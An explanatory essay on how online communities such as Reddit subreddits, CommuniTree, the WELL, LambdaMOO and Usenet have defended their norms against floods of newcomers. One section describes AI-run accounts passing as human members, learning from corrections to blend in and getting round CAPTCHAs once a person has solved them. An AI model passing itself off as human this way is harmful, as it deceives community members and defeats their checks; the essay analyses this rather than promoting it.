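# How online communities have defended their norms against floods of newcomers

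## Why a flood of newcomers threatens a community's norms

An online community is a group of people who keep returning to the same virtual place, such as a mailing list, a web forum, a wiki or one of Reddit's topic boards, called subreddits, to talk, trade information, learn or play. Such communities have existed since the late 1970s, and many let anybody join. Sometimes a community receives more newcomers than its members can teach, and it may lose the habits that made it distinctive. The usual name for this, "Eternal September", comes from Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, where an influx of beginners never let up.

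### What a norm is and how newcomers learn it

A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how members behave. Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, borrow a distinction from social psychology between descriptive norms, which people infer from what others usually do, and injunctive norms, which they infer from what others encourage or punish. A newcomer (an account that has recently joined, whoever or whatever runs it) can pick up a descriptive norm by scrolling through a page, but learning an injunctive norm takes more work because the newcomer has to find the rules or see someone else get told off.

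Newcomers can easily break some norms by accident. On r/NoSleep, a subreddit for horror fiction, commenters must write as if every story were true. Even complimenting the author on a "nice story" breaks this rule, according to *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill, 2016). Newcomers from the rest of Reddit, where compliments are good manners, will break it by trying to be polite.

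Some communities have more distinctive norms than others. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2018) examined 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 leading subreddits over ten months. They found that some norms, such as those against personal attacks, held almost everywhere on Reddit, while others were shared by groups of subreddits or were specific to one. A flood of newcomers presumably endangers the local norms first, since people from elsewhere on the site already know the general ones.

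Newcomers learn by reading before they post, by copying what they see and by being corrected. Rajadesingan and colleagues tried to measure how much each contributes, using political subreddits whose level of rudeness was steady and distinctive. They scored comments with software that estimates what share of readers would find a comment rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Four processes could keep the level steady while members came and went:

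- The people who choose to join might already behave in the local way.
- They might adjust before their first comment.
- They might adjust afterwards, in response to what happens to them.
- The ones who fit badly might leave.

Newcomers' adjustment before their first comment had the largest effect. The researchers isolated it by comparing newcomers' first comments in each subreddit with what the same people had written in other political subreddits a month earlier. The first comments nearly matched the new subreddit's level of rudeness, but the same people stayed as rude as before elsewhere.

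Gaps in the data probably make this result look stronger than it is. The researchers could not recover 57% of the comments that moderators had removed, most of which a bot had likely deleted within seconds, so the data leaves out some bad first attempts. They also picked subreddits where the norm had held, so the study doesn't show what happens when the norm fails. Still, if newcomers mostly take their cue from the page they see, a community's norms depend heavily on who wrote that page.

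### Two beer sites, and who changes whom

The best-known study of newcomers taking up a community's ways is *No Country for Old Members* (2013), by Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and four colleagues. They followed the members of two beer-review sites, each more than ten years old, from their first post to their last. Reviewers on one of the sites could refer to a beer's smell as "aroma" or as the letter S, an example given in *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a post on the linguist Adam Kilgarriff's blog. The researchers could see which term was usual at any time and who used which.

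New members' early reviews did not match the language of the site. Over time they learned its vocabulary, and many then began adding expressions of their own and quickly picking up other people's. About a third of the way through their time on the site, they stopped doing so and kept the words of their own cohort while the community's usage changed. This turning point came at about the same fraction of a member's stay whether that stay lasted one year or ten, so the survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) describes it as depending on how long a member would end up staying.

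So newcomers do pick up a community's ways, but the long-time members best placed to teach them may be teaching the usage of a few years ago. Some of what those members see as decline could be ordinary change that they have stopped following. They seem to stop adapting only to that community, though, and can still learn the ways of a new one. Tan and Lee (2015), in *All Who Wander*, tracked 157,000 Reddit users with at least 50 posts each and found that they kept trying new subreddits, about 2.5 for every ten posts, and kept adopting the language of each.

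Vocabulary is only a stand-in for conduct. Nobody gets banned for writing "aroma". It is easy to count, however, and so most of the large studies use it, including the one that bears most directly on whether newcomers change a community as much as it changes them. Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, modelled comments in 112 young subreddits as a mixture. Each word comes either from the subreddit's own vocabulary or from that of some other subreddit where the writer had posted the month before. For a user in subreddit *r*, the share that comes from the subreddit's own vocabulary is

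$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{s} e^{\alpha_r+\beta_s}}$$

where the sum runs over the other subreddits *s* in the user's recent past, α is larger for communities that let in more outside language, and β is larger for habits that travel well. The researchers then tested the mixture on comments it had not seen, against a model in which newcomers conform completely and another in which they do not conform at all. The mixture predicted best. It beat complete conformity by a modest margin, and both left the no-conformity model far behind. Influence runs both ways, then, but the community's pull on the newcomer is much the stronger, and the model assigned most conformity to subreddits with narrow topics and strict rules.

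These subreddits were growing at an ordinary pace. Koshy and colleagues cite a study of actual floods by Lin and others (2017), which covered a handful of subreddits that each gained a huge surge of users when Reddit added them to the default feed. Lin's group found no significant change in language. A flood evidently does not dissolve a community by itself, which raises the question of what a community needs to have in place to withstand one.

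### An invented example of absorption

Suppose a forum has 500 regulars, and each can teach its norms to two newcomers a month by answering common questions, pointing to the rules and explaining running jokes. Together, the regulars can teach 1,000 newcomers a month, so if 800 people join at once each year, the regulars can teach them all within a month.

If 3,000 people join every month and the regulars can correct only 1,000 of them, 4,000 newcomers will have gone uncorrected after two months and 24,000 after a year. Long before the year ends, most of what a newcomer reads will have been written by other recent arrivals. Newcomers will still copy what they read, as they always have, but the copying that used to maintain the norm will now spread whatever the recent arrivals happen to do, even if no one means any harm.

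The example understates the forum's capacity, because corrected newcomers can go on to correct others. If 40% of them stay and start correcting others the next month, the 500 regulars become 900 and then 1,620, who can handle 3,240 newcomers in the third month, and the forum has caught up with its intake. If they take a year to start, all 24,000 newcomers will have arrived before the first recruit can help. On one breast-cancer forum, members' language took eight or nine months to settle, which is close to the slow case.

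A larger community also has more trolls, a problem that has little to do with teaching newcomers. In *Growing Pains*, a Stanford lecture, Bernstein supposes that one person in a thousand is a determined troll. A community of 100 would probably have none, and a community of 1,000 could block the one it has. A community of 100,000 would have about a hundred, enough to organise.

### Entry control and norm enforcement

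The invented forum can close its shortfall through entry control or norm enforcement. Entry control limits who may join or post, through measures such as fees, waiting periods, applications or invitations. Norm enforcement responds to conduct after entry, through measures such as correction, downvoting, removal or bans. With entry control alone, the forum would have to turn away two thirds of its arrivals. With correction alone, each regular would have to correct six newcomers a month instead of two. Removing or downvoting posts is quicker than correcting their authors and also changes what the next arrival reads, but a newcomer whose post silently disappears may learn nothing from it.

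The standard catalogue of such measures is *Building Successful Online Communities* (2012), by Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon and Paul Resnick of the University of Michigan. Carnegie Mellon University's *New Book Draws Lessons From Social Science* (2012) presented it as help for organisers, whose attempts at social sites often fail. Kraut and Resnick put their advice as numbered "design claims", each a prediction about what a given choice will do. The claims that matter most for floods, as the list *OC Kraut Design Claims* gives them, are these:

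| Measure | When it acts | Claimed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Making people pay or wait | Before joining | Those who join are likelier to value the community |
| A test task, outside credentials or a referral from a member | Before joining | Screens out some undesirable members |
| Practice areas ("sandboxes") and access that widens in steps | First weeks | Less harm while newcomers learn; sandboxes also speed up the learning |
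| Formal mentoring by established members | First weeks | More commitment, better knowledge of how to behave |
| A forfeitable bond, or a sponsor who stakes a reputation | From entry onwards | The community can punish misconduct more effectively |
| Displaying examples of good conduct | Any time | Members know what others expect and do it more |
| Removing, moving or labelling bad posts | After a breach | Limits the damage; moving a post meets less resistance than removing it |
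| Penalties that rise by degrees, consistent criteria, a right of appeal | After a breach | Members accept the decisions as legitimate |
| Gags and bans | After a breach | Work only if the offender cannot easily return under another account, or does not notice the ban |

According to a few of the claims, the obvious remedy can backfire. Displaying many examples of bad conduct leads members to think it is common and expected, which is the invented forum's problem on a smaller scale. Even a prominent list of rules may suggest that people often break them.

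Kraut and Resnick derived these claims largely from economics and psychology, and the support for them is uneven. In his teaching notes *Newcomers and Hazing*, Reagle discusses the claim that entry barriers may make those who get in more committed, alongside a classic experiment by Aronson and Mills. They randomly assigned 63 people to a severe initiation, a mild one or none, then had them rate a group discussion. The severe group gave an average rating of 97.6, compared with 81.8 for the mild group and 80.2 for those with no initiation. Random assignment rules out the explanation that only keen people put up with the severe initiation. But the mild initiation made little difference, and the experiment measured first impressions in a laboratory rather than years of good conduct on a forum.

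### Why a community cannot simply shut the door

Communities need newcomers to replace members who leave. *Evidence-based social design*, a draft book introduction by Resnick and Kraut, describes this as a basic problem for established communities as well as young ones. It adds that online groups have a weak hold on their members because joining and leaving are easy and a comparable group is always a click away. Newcomers can also bring new ideas when the regulars have run out.

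Most newcomers do not stay long. Reagle quotes figures from the 2012 book showing that 68% of newcomers to Usenet were never seen again after they first appeared, and that 60% of people who registered as Wikipedia editors made no further edits after their first 24 hours. At the Usenet rate, a group needs more than 300 newcomers for 100 to return.

The losses also make correction wasteful. In the invented forum, if 60% of each month's 3,000 newcomers will leave anyway, only 1,200 need teaching, not far above the 1,000 the regulars can correct. But the regulars can't tell in advance who will stay. If they spread their corrections evenly, 400 go to people who will stay and 600 to people who won't. A fee or a waiting period might sort newcomers beforehand by putting off those with little interest, but it will also put off some who would have become good members if they could have tried the forum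 first.

### Keeping a standard and keeping the membership human

Most norms govern conduct, such as staying on topic, not insulting people, and going along with the story. A reader can check a post against these norms without knowing anything about its author, and a community that cares only about conduct has no particular reason to mind if a program wrote a post that meets them. A human-only norm requires members to be people, so nothing in the text of a post can breach it. A courteous and accurate account run by software breaks this norm, though a human spammer does not.

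For a long time a community could pursue both aims with much the same tools, because automated accounts tended to write so badly that they failed its standards of conduct. Those tools no longer serve both aims when a community faces an undetectable AI participant, an account whose AI-written posts members and moderators cannot tell from a person's by reading them. The operator is the person or organisation that runs one or more AI accounts. "Undetectable" refers to reading alone, since a payment record or the operator's carelessness might still reveal that an AI writes the posts.

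Correcting newcomers, the usual way to absorb them, does nothing to protect a human-only norm and may even undermine it. When a member tells an AI account that it has missed a local custom, the operator learns how to make the next post fit in better. An AI that has read the rules and a few thousand old threads before its first comment has also done what Rajadesingan's newcomers did, but more thoroughly. If the invented forum's 3,000 monthly arrivals were all accounts like this, they might need no correcting, and the 500 regulars would think the month had gone well.

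Kraut and Resnick recommend identity checks and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, to limit automated attacks. Of their claims, this one comes closest to the aim of keeping a community human-only. But a CAPTCHA at registration checks for a person only at that moment, so it cannot stop someone from solving it and then handing the account to an AI.

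## CommuniTree, the WELL and LambdaMOO: early systems and their administrators

The first public bulletin boards ran on home computers. A caller dialled in by modem, read earlier messages, left one and hung up so that someone else could call. In the late 1970s most callers were hobbyists who wanted to talk about computers. Modems were slow and expensive, which kept the number of newcomers small, though nobody had planned it that way. As this barrier weakened, operators had to find another way to limit newcomers or run their boards without one.

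### CommuniTree

CommuniTree, which went online in 1978, was one of the few early boards with a social purpose. The programmer John James and a small San Francisco group hoped it would become a community and help transform society, according to *bbs software*, a web page that gathers extracts about old boards. Most boards listed messages by date, but on CommuniTree any message could start a branch, and a branch that nobody added to stayed online as the record of a failed conversation. One area invited callers to create their own religion. ORIGINS, a movement with no leaders and nothing for sale, began there. Its followers promised to do things like finish a job every day, or ask for help and get it.

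Anyone with the phone number could read and post. Callers needed no password because there was nothing to break into. The program ran from the computer's memory, and the floppy disks, 280 kilobytes in all, held only the messages and an index. The operators did give passwords to a few people called fairwitnesses, who could hide messages they thought inappropriate.

Allucquère Rosanne Stone, who took part in CommuniTree's best years, described its end at a conference in Austin in 1990. As young people gained easier access to computers and modems, school students, at first mostly boys, found the board's phone number. The debates about spirit and society bored them, and they filled the board with obscene and scatological messages. The operators could not easily monitor messages as they arrived or remove them afterwards. Within a few months the board was dead. "The barbarian hordes mowed us down,"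 one veteran said. Stone blamed the design, which protected privacy throughout and opened every conference to everyone.

The fairwitnesses complicate this account a little, since CommuniTree evidently had some norm enforcement. But they could act only on messages. Callers had no accounts to ban, so a boy whose message had been removed could call back a minute later and leave another. At 300 bits per second, a common speed for home modems, a caller sending text without a pause could fill the disks' 280 kilobytes in under three hours, or perhaps twice that, since the software compressed messages. A few volunteers with passwords would have had to read everything about as fast as the students wrote it.

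Most people who know the story today know it from *A Group Is Its Own Worst Enemy*, a 2003 conference talk by the internet writer Clay Shirky. He argued that the students logged in and posted, as the system was built to let people do, and never attacked the machine, so no technical rule could have distinguished abuse from ordinary use. Shirky declined to settle whether the founders lacked the tools or were unwilling to censor, because he thought technical and social problems were too entangled to separate. The fairwitnesses suggest that reluctance or exhaustion played a larger part than he allowed.

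Shirky's talk is a retelling, and some of its details differ from other accounts. He dated the students' use of the school computer to 1978, while *bbs software* dates the vandalism and the shutdown to 1982. The writer Howard Rheingold, who printed out some of the ORIGINS messages, remembered the board as still active in 1982 and 1983. Shirky said the founders shut the site down, whereas Stone described it as choking. The sources also disagree on the city, which Rheingold gave as Santa Cruz. Nobody seems to have recorded how many students called or how many messages they left.

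Shirky left out a later part of Stone's account, in which several of the board's young participants went on to write their own systems. These were less visionary but much better at handling messages.

### The WELL

The WELL (Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link) opened in 1985 just north of San Francisco. Stewart Brand, the publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and Larry Brilliant, who ran a company that sold conferencing software, set it up as a business. Like CommuniTree, it let strangers talk about anything they liked over telephone lines, but it differed in four relevant ways.

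WELL members paid for access, at first roughly $8 a month plus $2 for each hour online. They could choose any display name, but a fixed login appeared beside it, and other members could look up the real name behind the login. Each discussion area, called a conference, had one or more member hosts who started topics, calmed quarrels and could hide posts. The staff also held regular parties at the office, where people who had argued online met in person.

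Of the four, the charges did the most to limit growth, and phone bills added to the cost for anyone outside the WELL's local calling area. The charges were meant to pay for the service, and Brand wanted them low. Charging was common on dial-up systems, where lines were scarce. *bbs software* describes DiversiDial, a mid-1980s chat program whose operators mostly charged $15 or $20 a month. Some set the price by how long a caller could stay on before the system cut the call. Sites such as MetaFilter later used fees as a deliberate defence of their norms.

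The WELL would probably have stopped CommuniTree's students by requiring a name and a means of payment to get an account, and by having hosts who knew which account to complain about. The price alone would hardly have stopped them, since three hours of connection, enough to fill CommuniTree's disks, would have cost about $6 on top of the monthly fee.

Hosts enforced the norms. Named membership mainly gave their decisions some force, since a member who behaved badly could not simply come back the next day as someone else. The parties presumably helped teach the norms, at least to members who lived close enough to attend.

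The WELL also took in at least one wave of newcomers when fans of the rock band the Grateful Dead joined in large numbers soon after it opened. As Rheingold recalled in *The Virtual Community* (1993), many of them kept to the conferences about the band. The other members did not have to teach them, and the fans' hourly charges helped keep the WELL open. Rheingold put the membership at about 8,000 by 1993.

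It is hard to tell which of these arrangements helped the WELL keep its norms, because it adopted them more or less together. It also drew many early members from the readers and friends of Brand's publications, who might have got along under looser rules. Rheingold, who wrote a book about the WELL, joined in its first year and loved it, and there is no comparable book by someone who disliked the hosts and left.

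### LambdaMOO under its wizards

LambdaMOO was free to use. It was a MUD (multi-user dungeon), a program that lets many people connect at once to a shared text world, where they walk between rooms, handle objects and talk live. A MOO is a MUD whose members can also program new rooms and objects. Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, started LambdaMOO in October 1990, modelled it on his own house and announced it on Usenet in early 1991.

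Curtis wrote the essay *Mudding* after running LambdaMOO for more than a year. He counted well over 3,500 people who had connected at least once. Between 700 and 800 connected in any week, and an average of 44 were online during the busiest hour. He guessed that over 90% of the members came from colleges and universities. *LambdaMOO*, a 2021 history from 50 Years of Text Games, reports that more than a hundred people were often online at peak hours within a year of the launch, which is hard to reconcile with Curtis's hourly table.

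At first, LambdaMOO's administrators, called wizards, made all the decisions, including how much storage each member got, who was right in a quarrel and what to do about offenders. When one member complained about another, Curtis would put the complaint to the accused, ask several other members what they thought and look for common threads in their answers. After many such cases, members asked him for a written statement of manners, and he wrote down the rules that his past decisions already implied. They included being polite, leaving revenge to the wizards and not "spoofing", which means making it look as if another character had said or done something.

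Members could also protect themselves with a "gag" command, which hid another character's words from their own screen. Curtis found that only 45 of almost 3,000 people were gagging anyone, and that members generally considered it rude.

Wizards on other MUDs punished the worst offenders by "toading" them, which meant changing a character's description, often to that of a warty toad, and putting the character on public display. Curtis and his colleagues disliked the spectacle and deleted the character instead. By Curtis's account, they had done this only a handful of times.

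But a deleted member could return. Curtis noted that anyone who had made a fool of themselves could abandon a character and create another, losing only the old name and the effort spent making it known. A LambdaMOO character was a "cheap pseudonym", an account name so easy to replace that its owner can shed a bad reputation.

LambdaMOO's wizards, who had already passed some of their duties to a board of experienced members, began requiring newcomers to request characters by email, which added some accountability. Curtis feared that this would stifle growth, but growth did not slow. The wizards also capped the number of simultaneous connections, kept red, black and grey lists of troublemakers, and added commands for suspending people. Blocking had little success, and they eventually dropped the cap.

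### The withdrawal and the petitions

On 9 December 1992 Curtis announced that the wizards were leaving what he called "the discipline/manners/arbitration business". Over 800 people a week were now connecting from almost 30 countries, and he wrote that the wizards were losing the battle to control and soothe them. He compared the wizards to mother birds whose chicks had grown up. From then on the wizards would be technicians who kept the machine running and secure, and the members would have to run their own society.

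That weekly figure is not far above the 700 to 800 in Curtis's essay. If both counts are right, the regular population had grown only modestly, and the disputes and a stream of newcomers who had not seen the earlier ones probably wore the wizards out.

Ludlow's *Crypto Anarchy Cyberstates and Pirate Utopias* reprints the two most useful accounts of what followed. One is a study of LambdaMOO's laws by the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin, who worked mainly from the members' public mailing lists. The other is a version of *help manners*, an essay by Charles Stivale, a member. They sometimes disagree. Mnookin puts the withdrawal in early 1993, while Stivale gives the December date, which the wizards later used.

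The first test came within months, in March 1993. A player called Mr. Bungle used a program known as a voodoo doll to make it appear that other people's characters were performing violent sexual acts in the house's public living room. The people behind those characters were horrified. Members held an online meeting, which Mr. Bungle briefly attended, but LambdaMOO had no body to judge the case and no agreed penalty. One wizard then expelled Mr. Bungle on his own authority, although the wizards had said they would no longer do this.

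Julian Dibbell's *A Rape in Cyberspace*, published in the Village Voice in 1993, made the case famous. Dibbell was a member but was not there that night, and he said so in the article.

Curtis then built a way for members to make decisions that bound the wizards. (Mnookin treats it as part of the withdrawal, but Stivale and 50 Years of Text Games place it after the assault.) As Mnookin describes it, the procedure had four steps:

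1. Any member whose character was at least thirty days old could write a petition, and the system opened a mailing list for debating it.
2. Once ten people had signed, a wizard checked that the subject was suitable and that the proposal was precise, technically feasible, safe for the system and unlikely to break real-world law. Wizards were not supposed to reject a petition because they disliked it.
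3. The petition then needed signatures equal to 5% of the average number of votes cast on past ballots.
4. Voting lasted two weeks, and a proposal passed if it got at least two yes votes for every no.

By February 1996 the members had passed 44 ballots. Some tightened entry, for example by letting experienced members throw an ill-behaved guest off the system for an hour, and two tried to limit the growth of the population. LambdaMOO by then had about 6,000 registered characters, and applicants waited about eight weeks for one. That wait probably hindered banned members seeking new characters more than the email rule had, though anyone could still visit as a guest.

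Another ballot created arbitration. Anyone who had been a member for at least four months could volunteer as an arbitrator, and anyone who had suffered an injury, loosely defined, could bring a case against one other member. The arbitrator heard both sides, argued in public with whoever joined the case's mailing list, and could order nearly any penalty inside LambdaMOO, up to permanent expulsion. The other arbitrators could overturn the decision if at least five of them voted against it and they outnumbered those who voted for it.

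One example is the case against a member called lucifuge2, who kept using commands that dragged other characters to places such as "the cinder pile". Almost everyone agreed that this was obnoxious, but some members thought it was free speech and that victims should use the gag command. A victim replied that gagging the player would leave her open to humiliation, because her friends would still see whatever the player did to her. Others blamed whoever had written the commands. It also emerged that the person had already been punished several times, under other names, for nearly the same behaviour. The arbitrator first proposed to reveal where the player was connecting from, but after the public argument switched to two months of restricted powers, in a new category named after the "time out" at a day-care centre. Another case against the same person ended in permanent expulsion.

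### Why voting did not relieve the wizards

An arbitrator's ruling settled only the dispute at hand. It set no precedent and could not change a rule. Members had voted for a statement that the community did not tolerate sexual harassment, but nobody had the authority to decide whether it was binding or advisory, so the question came up again in every harassment case. In the terms of the invented forum with 500 regulars, LambdaMOO's members were spending their time teaching the same lesson repeatedly to a changing audience.

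A proposal for an elected court to settle such questions won a majority of the votes but not two thirds. The same happened to a proposal to make expulsion the recommended penalty for virtual rape, which got 541 votes to 379, or 59%. Mnookin describes two camps, the "formalizers", who wanted firmer laws, and the "resisters", who thought it absurd for a game to have any. One of the resisters' ballots would have let members opt out of arbitration and settle quarrels by hitting each other with virtual plastic bats. It lost by 376 votes to 345. Nearly everybody thought arbitration was failing, but neither camp had the votes to replace it. On most ballots, only about a fifth of the eligible members who logged in voted. According to 50 Years of Text Games, many core members gradually stopped coming.

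The wizards were still drawn into disputes, because only they could carry out what the members decided. A wizard had to check each petition, write down how it would work before the vote and program it afterwards. Only a wizard could carry out most of the arbitrators' penalties. Each of these steps required judgement, and the losing side could accuse the wizard of bias. Routine maintenance also became political. One member ran a program that created and destroyed hundreds of objects to get one numbered 93939, using up numbers that everyone shared. A wizard brought a formal case, and much of the debate was about when wizards could act without bringing a case.

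On 16 May 1996 the wizards took back their authority. *Shutdown-petition*, a forum post, reproduces part of their announcement. They wrote that the line between technical and social decisions "is not a clear one, and never can be". They said that members harassed them whenever they crossed it, and that they would no longer tolerate this. They also said that in three and a half years nobody had found a way to stop disruptive players from making the wizards' work intolerable. They kept the petitions and the arbitrators for the time being, but would now make social decisions openly when they saw fit.

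Members endorsed the change by 321 votes to 111, with 272 abstaining. One opponent thought consenting to it made as much sense as consenting to the sunrise. The wizards had also promised to close LambdaMOO after eight weeks' notice if at least as many members voted for closure as against. The closure vote, in March 1997, drew the largest turnout in LambdaMOO's history, with 1,406 members voting to keep it open and 95 to close it.

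Disputes became rarer after the wizards' return, and Mnookin reports that members who could not stand a situation could now persuade a sympathetic wizard to step in. This was close to how things had worked in 1991.

Stivale contrasts LambdaMOO with MediaMOO, which Amy Bruckman ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the same years. MediaMOO admitted only people doing research on media, and it published each member's real name and email address. Stivale credits the vetting with sparing it the mass influx that slowed LambdaMOO down. But applicants contested Bruckman's refusals, and in October 1993 she set up an elected council to advise her on admissions. Members then argued about what else the council was for, and it eventually dissolved.

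LambdaMOO is better documented than CommuniTree because its mailing lists and vote counts survived, but much of what happened there was private. In one 1994 case, the account depends heavily on who gives it. An arbitrator suspended a member called SamIAm for six months on charges that were kept secret, and Stivale presents this as an abuse of the process. He also discloses that he was in close contact with the accused and never saw the charges. When he discussed the essay at an online seminar, some participants rejected his interpretation. One of the wizards later denied that there had been any secret procedure.

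### Hosts and arbitrators

The WELL had about 8,000 members in 1993 and LambdaMOO about 6,000 characters in 1996, so size doesn't explain why the WELL's arrangements lasted and LambdaMOO's did not. Both also had some control over individual users, while CommuniTree had no way to control entry or exclude a caller. A few people could hide messages on CommuniTree, but that did not make up for the lack.

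LambdaMOO tried almost every measure except a fee. It dropped its cap on connections but kept registration, and its wizards stopped governing for three and a half years before resuming. Both LambdaMOO and the WELL asked ordinary members to enforce norms, but they did so differently, which probably mattered a good deal. A WELL host looked after one conference and could act alone with the tools that came with the job, and a member who disliked the host could read another conference. LambdaMOO's arbitrators had authority over the whole system, but they had to defend each ruling to any member who wanted to join in and then needed a wizard to carry it out.

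Money may also have mattered for a reason other than keeping people out. The WELL's charges paid for a small staff, whose job included dealing with complaints. LambdaMOO was free, and Curtis ran it alongside his other research. He was usually connected but idle, in a private room that others needed his permission to enter. He was disturbed to learn that members thought of him as a mysterious figure in a tower and were afraid to approach him.

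## Usenet and the September that never ended

The WELL had a paid staff, and LambdaMOO had wizards who could take back control when its members could not cope. Nobody had comparable authority over Usenet, which was much larger than either. Kollock and Smith (1994) reported that at the start of 1994 Usenet had several thousand discussion groups and roughly two million participants. Anyone whose university, employer or internet provider carried Usenet could post.

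### A network without an owner

Graduate students at Duke University and the University of North Carolina designed Usenet in late 1979 so that computers running the Unix operating system could exchange messages by telephone. They sorted the messages into topic areas called newsgroups. Bellovin, who helped design the method, explains it in *Netnews* (2023). A user posted to the local computer, which passed the post to its neighbours, and they passed it to theirs, until every site that carried the newsgroup had a copy. Each post had a unique identifier, so a computer could recognise duplicates and drop them.

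Usenet had no central computer holding its posts, so nobody could remove one by deleting it in a single place. It had no central list of members either. Users had accounts with a university or a company, and only the administrators there could close them. The designers expected some abuse and wanted a way to check who had sent a message. They knew that public-key cryptography could show that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but they could not work out how a site would know whose key was whose. Bellovin writes that they left authentication out because false security seemed worse than none. As a result, anyone with a little skill could post in someone else's name.

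They relied on norms instead, and for a while this worked. Bellovin doubts that the early users were better people than anyone else. Most had accounts at computer science departments or research laboratories, where someone above them could pressure them. When he joined Bell Labs, less than three years after Usenet began, a manager three levels up greeted him by mentioning his "flames", or angry posts. Bellovin had planned for one or two posts a day from at most 100 sites. By 1987 there were about 1,000 posts a day and 5,000 sites, according to American Heritage's *And Then There Was Usenet*.

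Usenet's closest thing to a government was the "Backbone Cabal", the administrators of the computers that relayed most of the traffic, who could decline to carry a newsgroup. In 1987 they refused to create one about drugs, although it had won the required vote. Grossman's *net.wars* (1997) recounts that three users responded by starting the "alt" family of newsgroups, where anyone could create a group on anything. The cabal later dissolved amid complaints that it lacked legitimacy. Bellovin points out that there was no obvious replacement, since nobody could say whether users, administrators or sites should have the votes. Votes on new newsgroups also attracted cheating. DeLaney's *Net.Legends.FAQ* (1994) credits neutral volunteers, who began counting the votes in August 1993, with a sharp fall in vote flooding.

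### The yearly September

Each autumn, universities gave accounts to new students, many of whom found Usenet. They asked questions that the regulars had answered dozens of times and reposted a chain letter called MAKE MONEY FAST. The regulars corrected them, and within a few months the students had learned the customs or lost interest.

Dave Fischer, the artist whose joke gave the later period its name, told Vice's *It's September, Forever* in 2015 that regulars advised newcomers to read for a week or two before posting. Anyone who ignored the advice and broke the etiquette was "flamed into submission". Newcomers also heard that Usenet was a serious place where a careless post would make them look foolish. Some took this seriously. The blogger Jerz, who first posted in 1993 as a doctoral student, began by hoping that he was doing it correctly, though he was slightly off topic, discussing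 the birth date of Jesus in a newsgroup about urban folklore. Some posting software also warned users that a message might cost the network hundreds or thousands of dollars, and at least one user remembers deleting posts because of it.

Usenet's regulars could manage this because most newcomers arrived in one batch each academic year, so the regulars had the rest of the year to deal with them. The invented forum could cope with a single yearly intake for the same reason.

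### What regulars could do about a bad post

Volunteers in each newsgroup wrote a list of frequently asked questions, or FAQ, and reposted it regularly because servers deleted old posts. For example, Chan (1994) posted version 2.50 of *alt.folklore.urban Frequently Asked Questions* on New Year's Day. A FAQ let one person answer a question for thousands of others, so a newsgroup could teach more newcomers. But newcomers had to know that the file existed and where to find it, and Grossman notes that regulars often told people to read the FAQ without telling them how.

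Public scolding corrected the offender and showed onlookers what the newsgroup punished. It worked best on people who expected to keep posting there under the same name. It also cluttered the newsgroup, since every rebuke was another off-topic post, and a newcomer might get thirty of them for one mistake.

A reader could also set up a killfile, a list of people or subjects for their own software to hide. In 1994, members of alt.tasteless, a newsgroup devoted to offensive humour, filled rec.pets.cats with posts about torturing cats. The cat owners learned to use killfiles, and the invaders eventually gave up. But according to *The Making of an Underclass*, a chapter of Grossman's book, the invaders had nearly lost their accounts by then because of complaints to their system administrators, so killfiles may have been only part of the reason. Like LambdaMOO's gag command, a killfile protected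 only the person who used it, so newcomers, who had none, still saw all the invaders' posts.

Complaints to administrators relied on the same pressure from above that had restrained the first users, and they could remove someone permanently. DeLaney reports that Robert McElwaine, who posted the same essays on free energy to newsgroup after newsgroup and refused to discuss them, apparently lost his university account and was not seen again. This worked because the administrator was willing to act and a university account was hard to replace. Neither condition held for long once companies began giving away trial accounts.

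A newsgroup could also choose moderation, in which the software sent each post to a moderator, who circulated only suitable posts. Members of an open newsgroup could propose converting it, according to the *Moderated Newsgroups FAQ*. Grossman thought moderation worked but disliked that someone had to give up a great deal of time and that people with urgent questions had to wait for an answer.

### When America Online connected

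America Online (AOL), a dial-up service aimed at families, gave its customers access to Usenet on 28 February 1994, after weeks of testing (Driscoll, 2023, *Do we misremember Eternal September?*). Most retellings trace Usenet's troubles to this event but wrongly date it to September 1993. The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, gives the September date in an entry quoted in *The September that never ended*, and so do Vice and Smith (2020) in *No More Eternal Septembers*. Grossman dates the same event to March 1994, a day or so late.

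Fischer had already made his joke by then, in January 1994. Someone on alt.folklore.computers had asked about the longest discussion in Usenet's history, and Billy Chambless, of the University of Southern Mississippi, wondered whether to count the repetitive ones that new students started each autumn. Fischer replied that the question was moot, because September 1993 would go down in history "as the September that never ended". Driscoll found that nobody in the discussion mentioned AOL. The participants recalled earlier alarms from the late 1980s, when Usenet was connected to the bulletin-board network FidoNet and the online service CompuServe.

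The immediate irritant was probably Delphi, a commercial service that opened its own connection in early 1993. That autumn, after an ill-informed post from a Delphi customer, regulars were already joking that it was always September somewhere on the net, and Fischer applied the joke to Delphi's users in particular earlier in January. Delphi had only about 100,000 subscribers, which Grossman considers small compared with a year's intake of students, but newcomers were no longer arriving in a single season. Later writers seem to have taken the date from Fischer's joke but blamed what happened five weeks afterwards.

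AOL did cause trouble when it joined Usenet. It put alt.best.of.internet at the top of a list of newsgroups for its roughly one million subscribers to try. The newsgroup's strict and unusual rule was that members could only repost good messages from elsewhere, with no comments and nothing original. AOL's customers posted greetings there instead. The regulars answered with tirades about reading the FAQ, others joined in, and within a couple of months the arguments had buried the reposts. Grossman thought the regulars' replies were worse noise than the greetings.

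A user named Edward Reid then looked at what AOL's customers saw on their screens. They paid $3.50 an hour and could not read or write offline, so they hurried. The software did not clearly distinguish private replies from public ones, and it could not search or quote the post being answered. It also limited how many posts it showed in a newsgroup, which made the FAQ hard to find. Driscoll adds that new posts did not appear at once, so people sent them again. AOL also made Usenet look like the rest of its service, and many customers may not have known they had left it.

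CompuServe, which had nearly twice as many subscribers, saw this and built its own connection more carefully. It never got the same reputation. That suggests the software caused much of the damage, although CompuServe's customers were more often business people and computer enthusiasts, whom the regulars found easier to like.

### Hostility to AOL's customers

AOL customers were easy to identify because their addresses all ended in aol.com. New students posted from hundreds of universities, so regulars had no single group to blame for foolish posts, but each clumsy post from AOL confirmed their low opinion of it. Some regulars blocked the whole domain, and a newsgroup called alt.aol-sucks attracted people who enjoyed complaining about the service.

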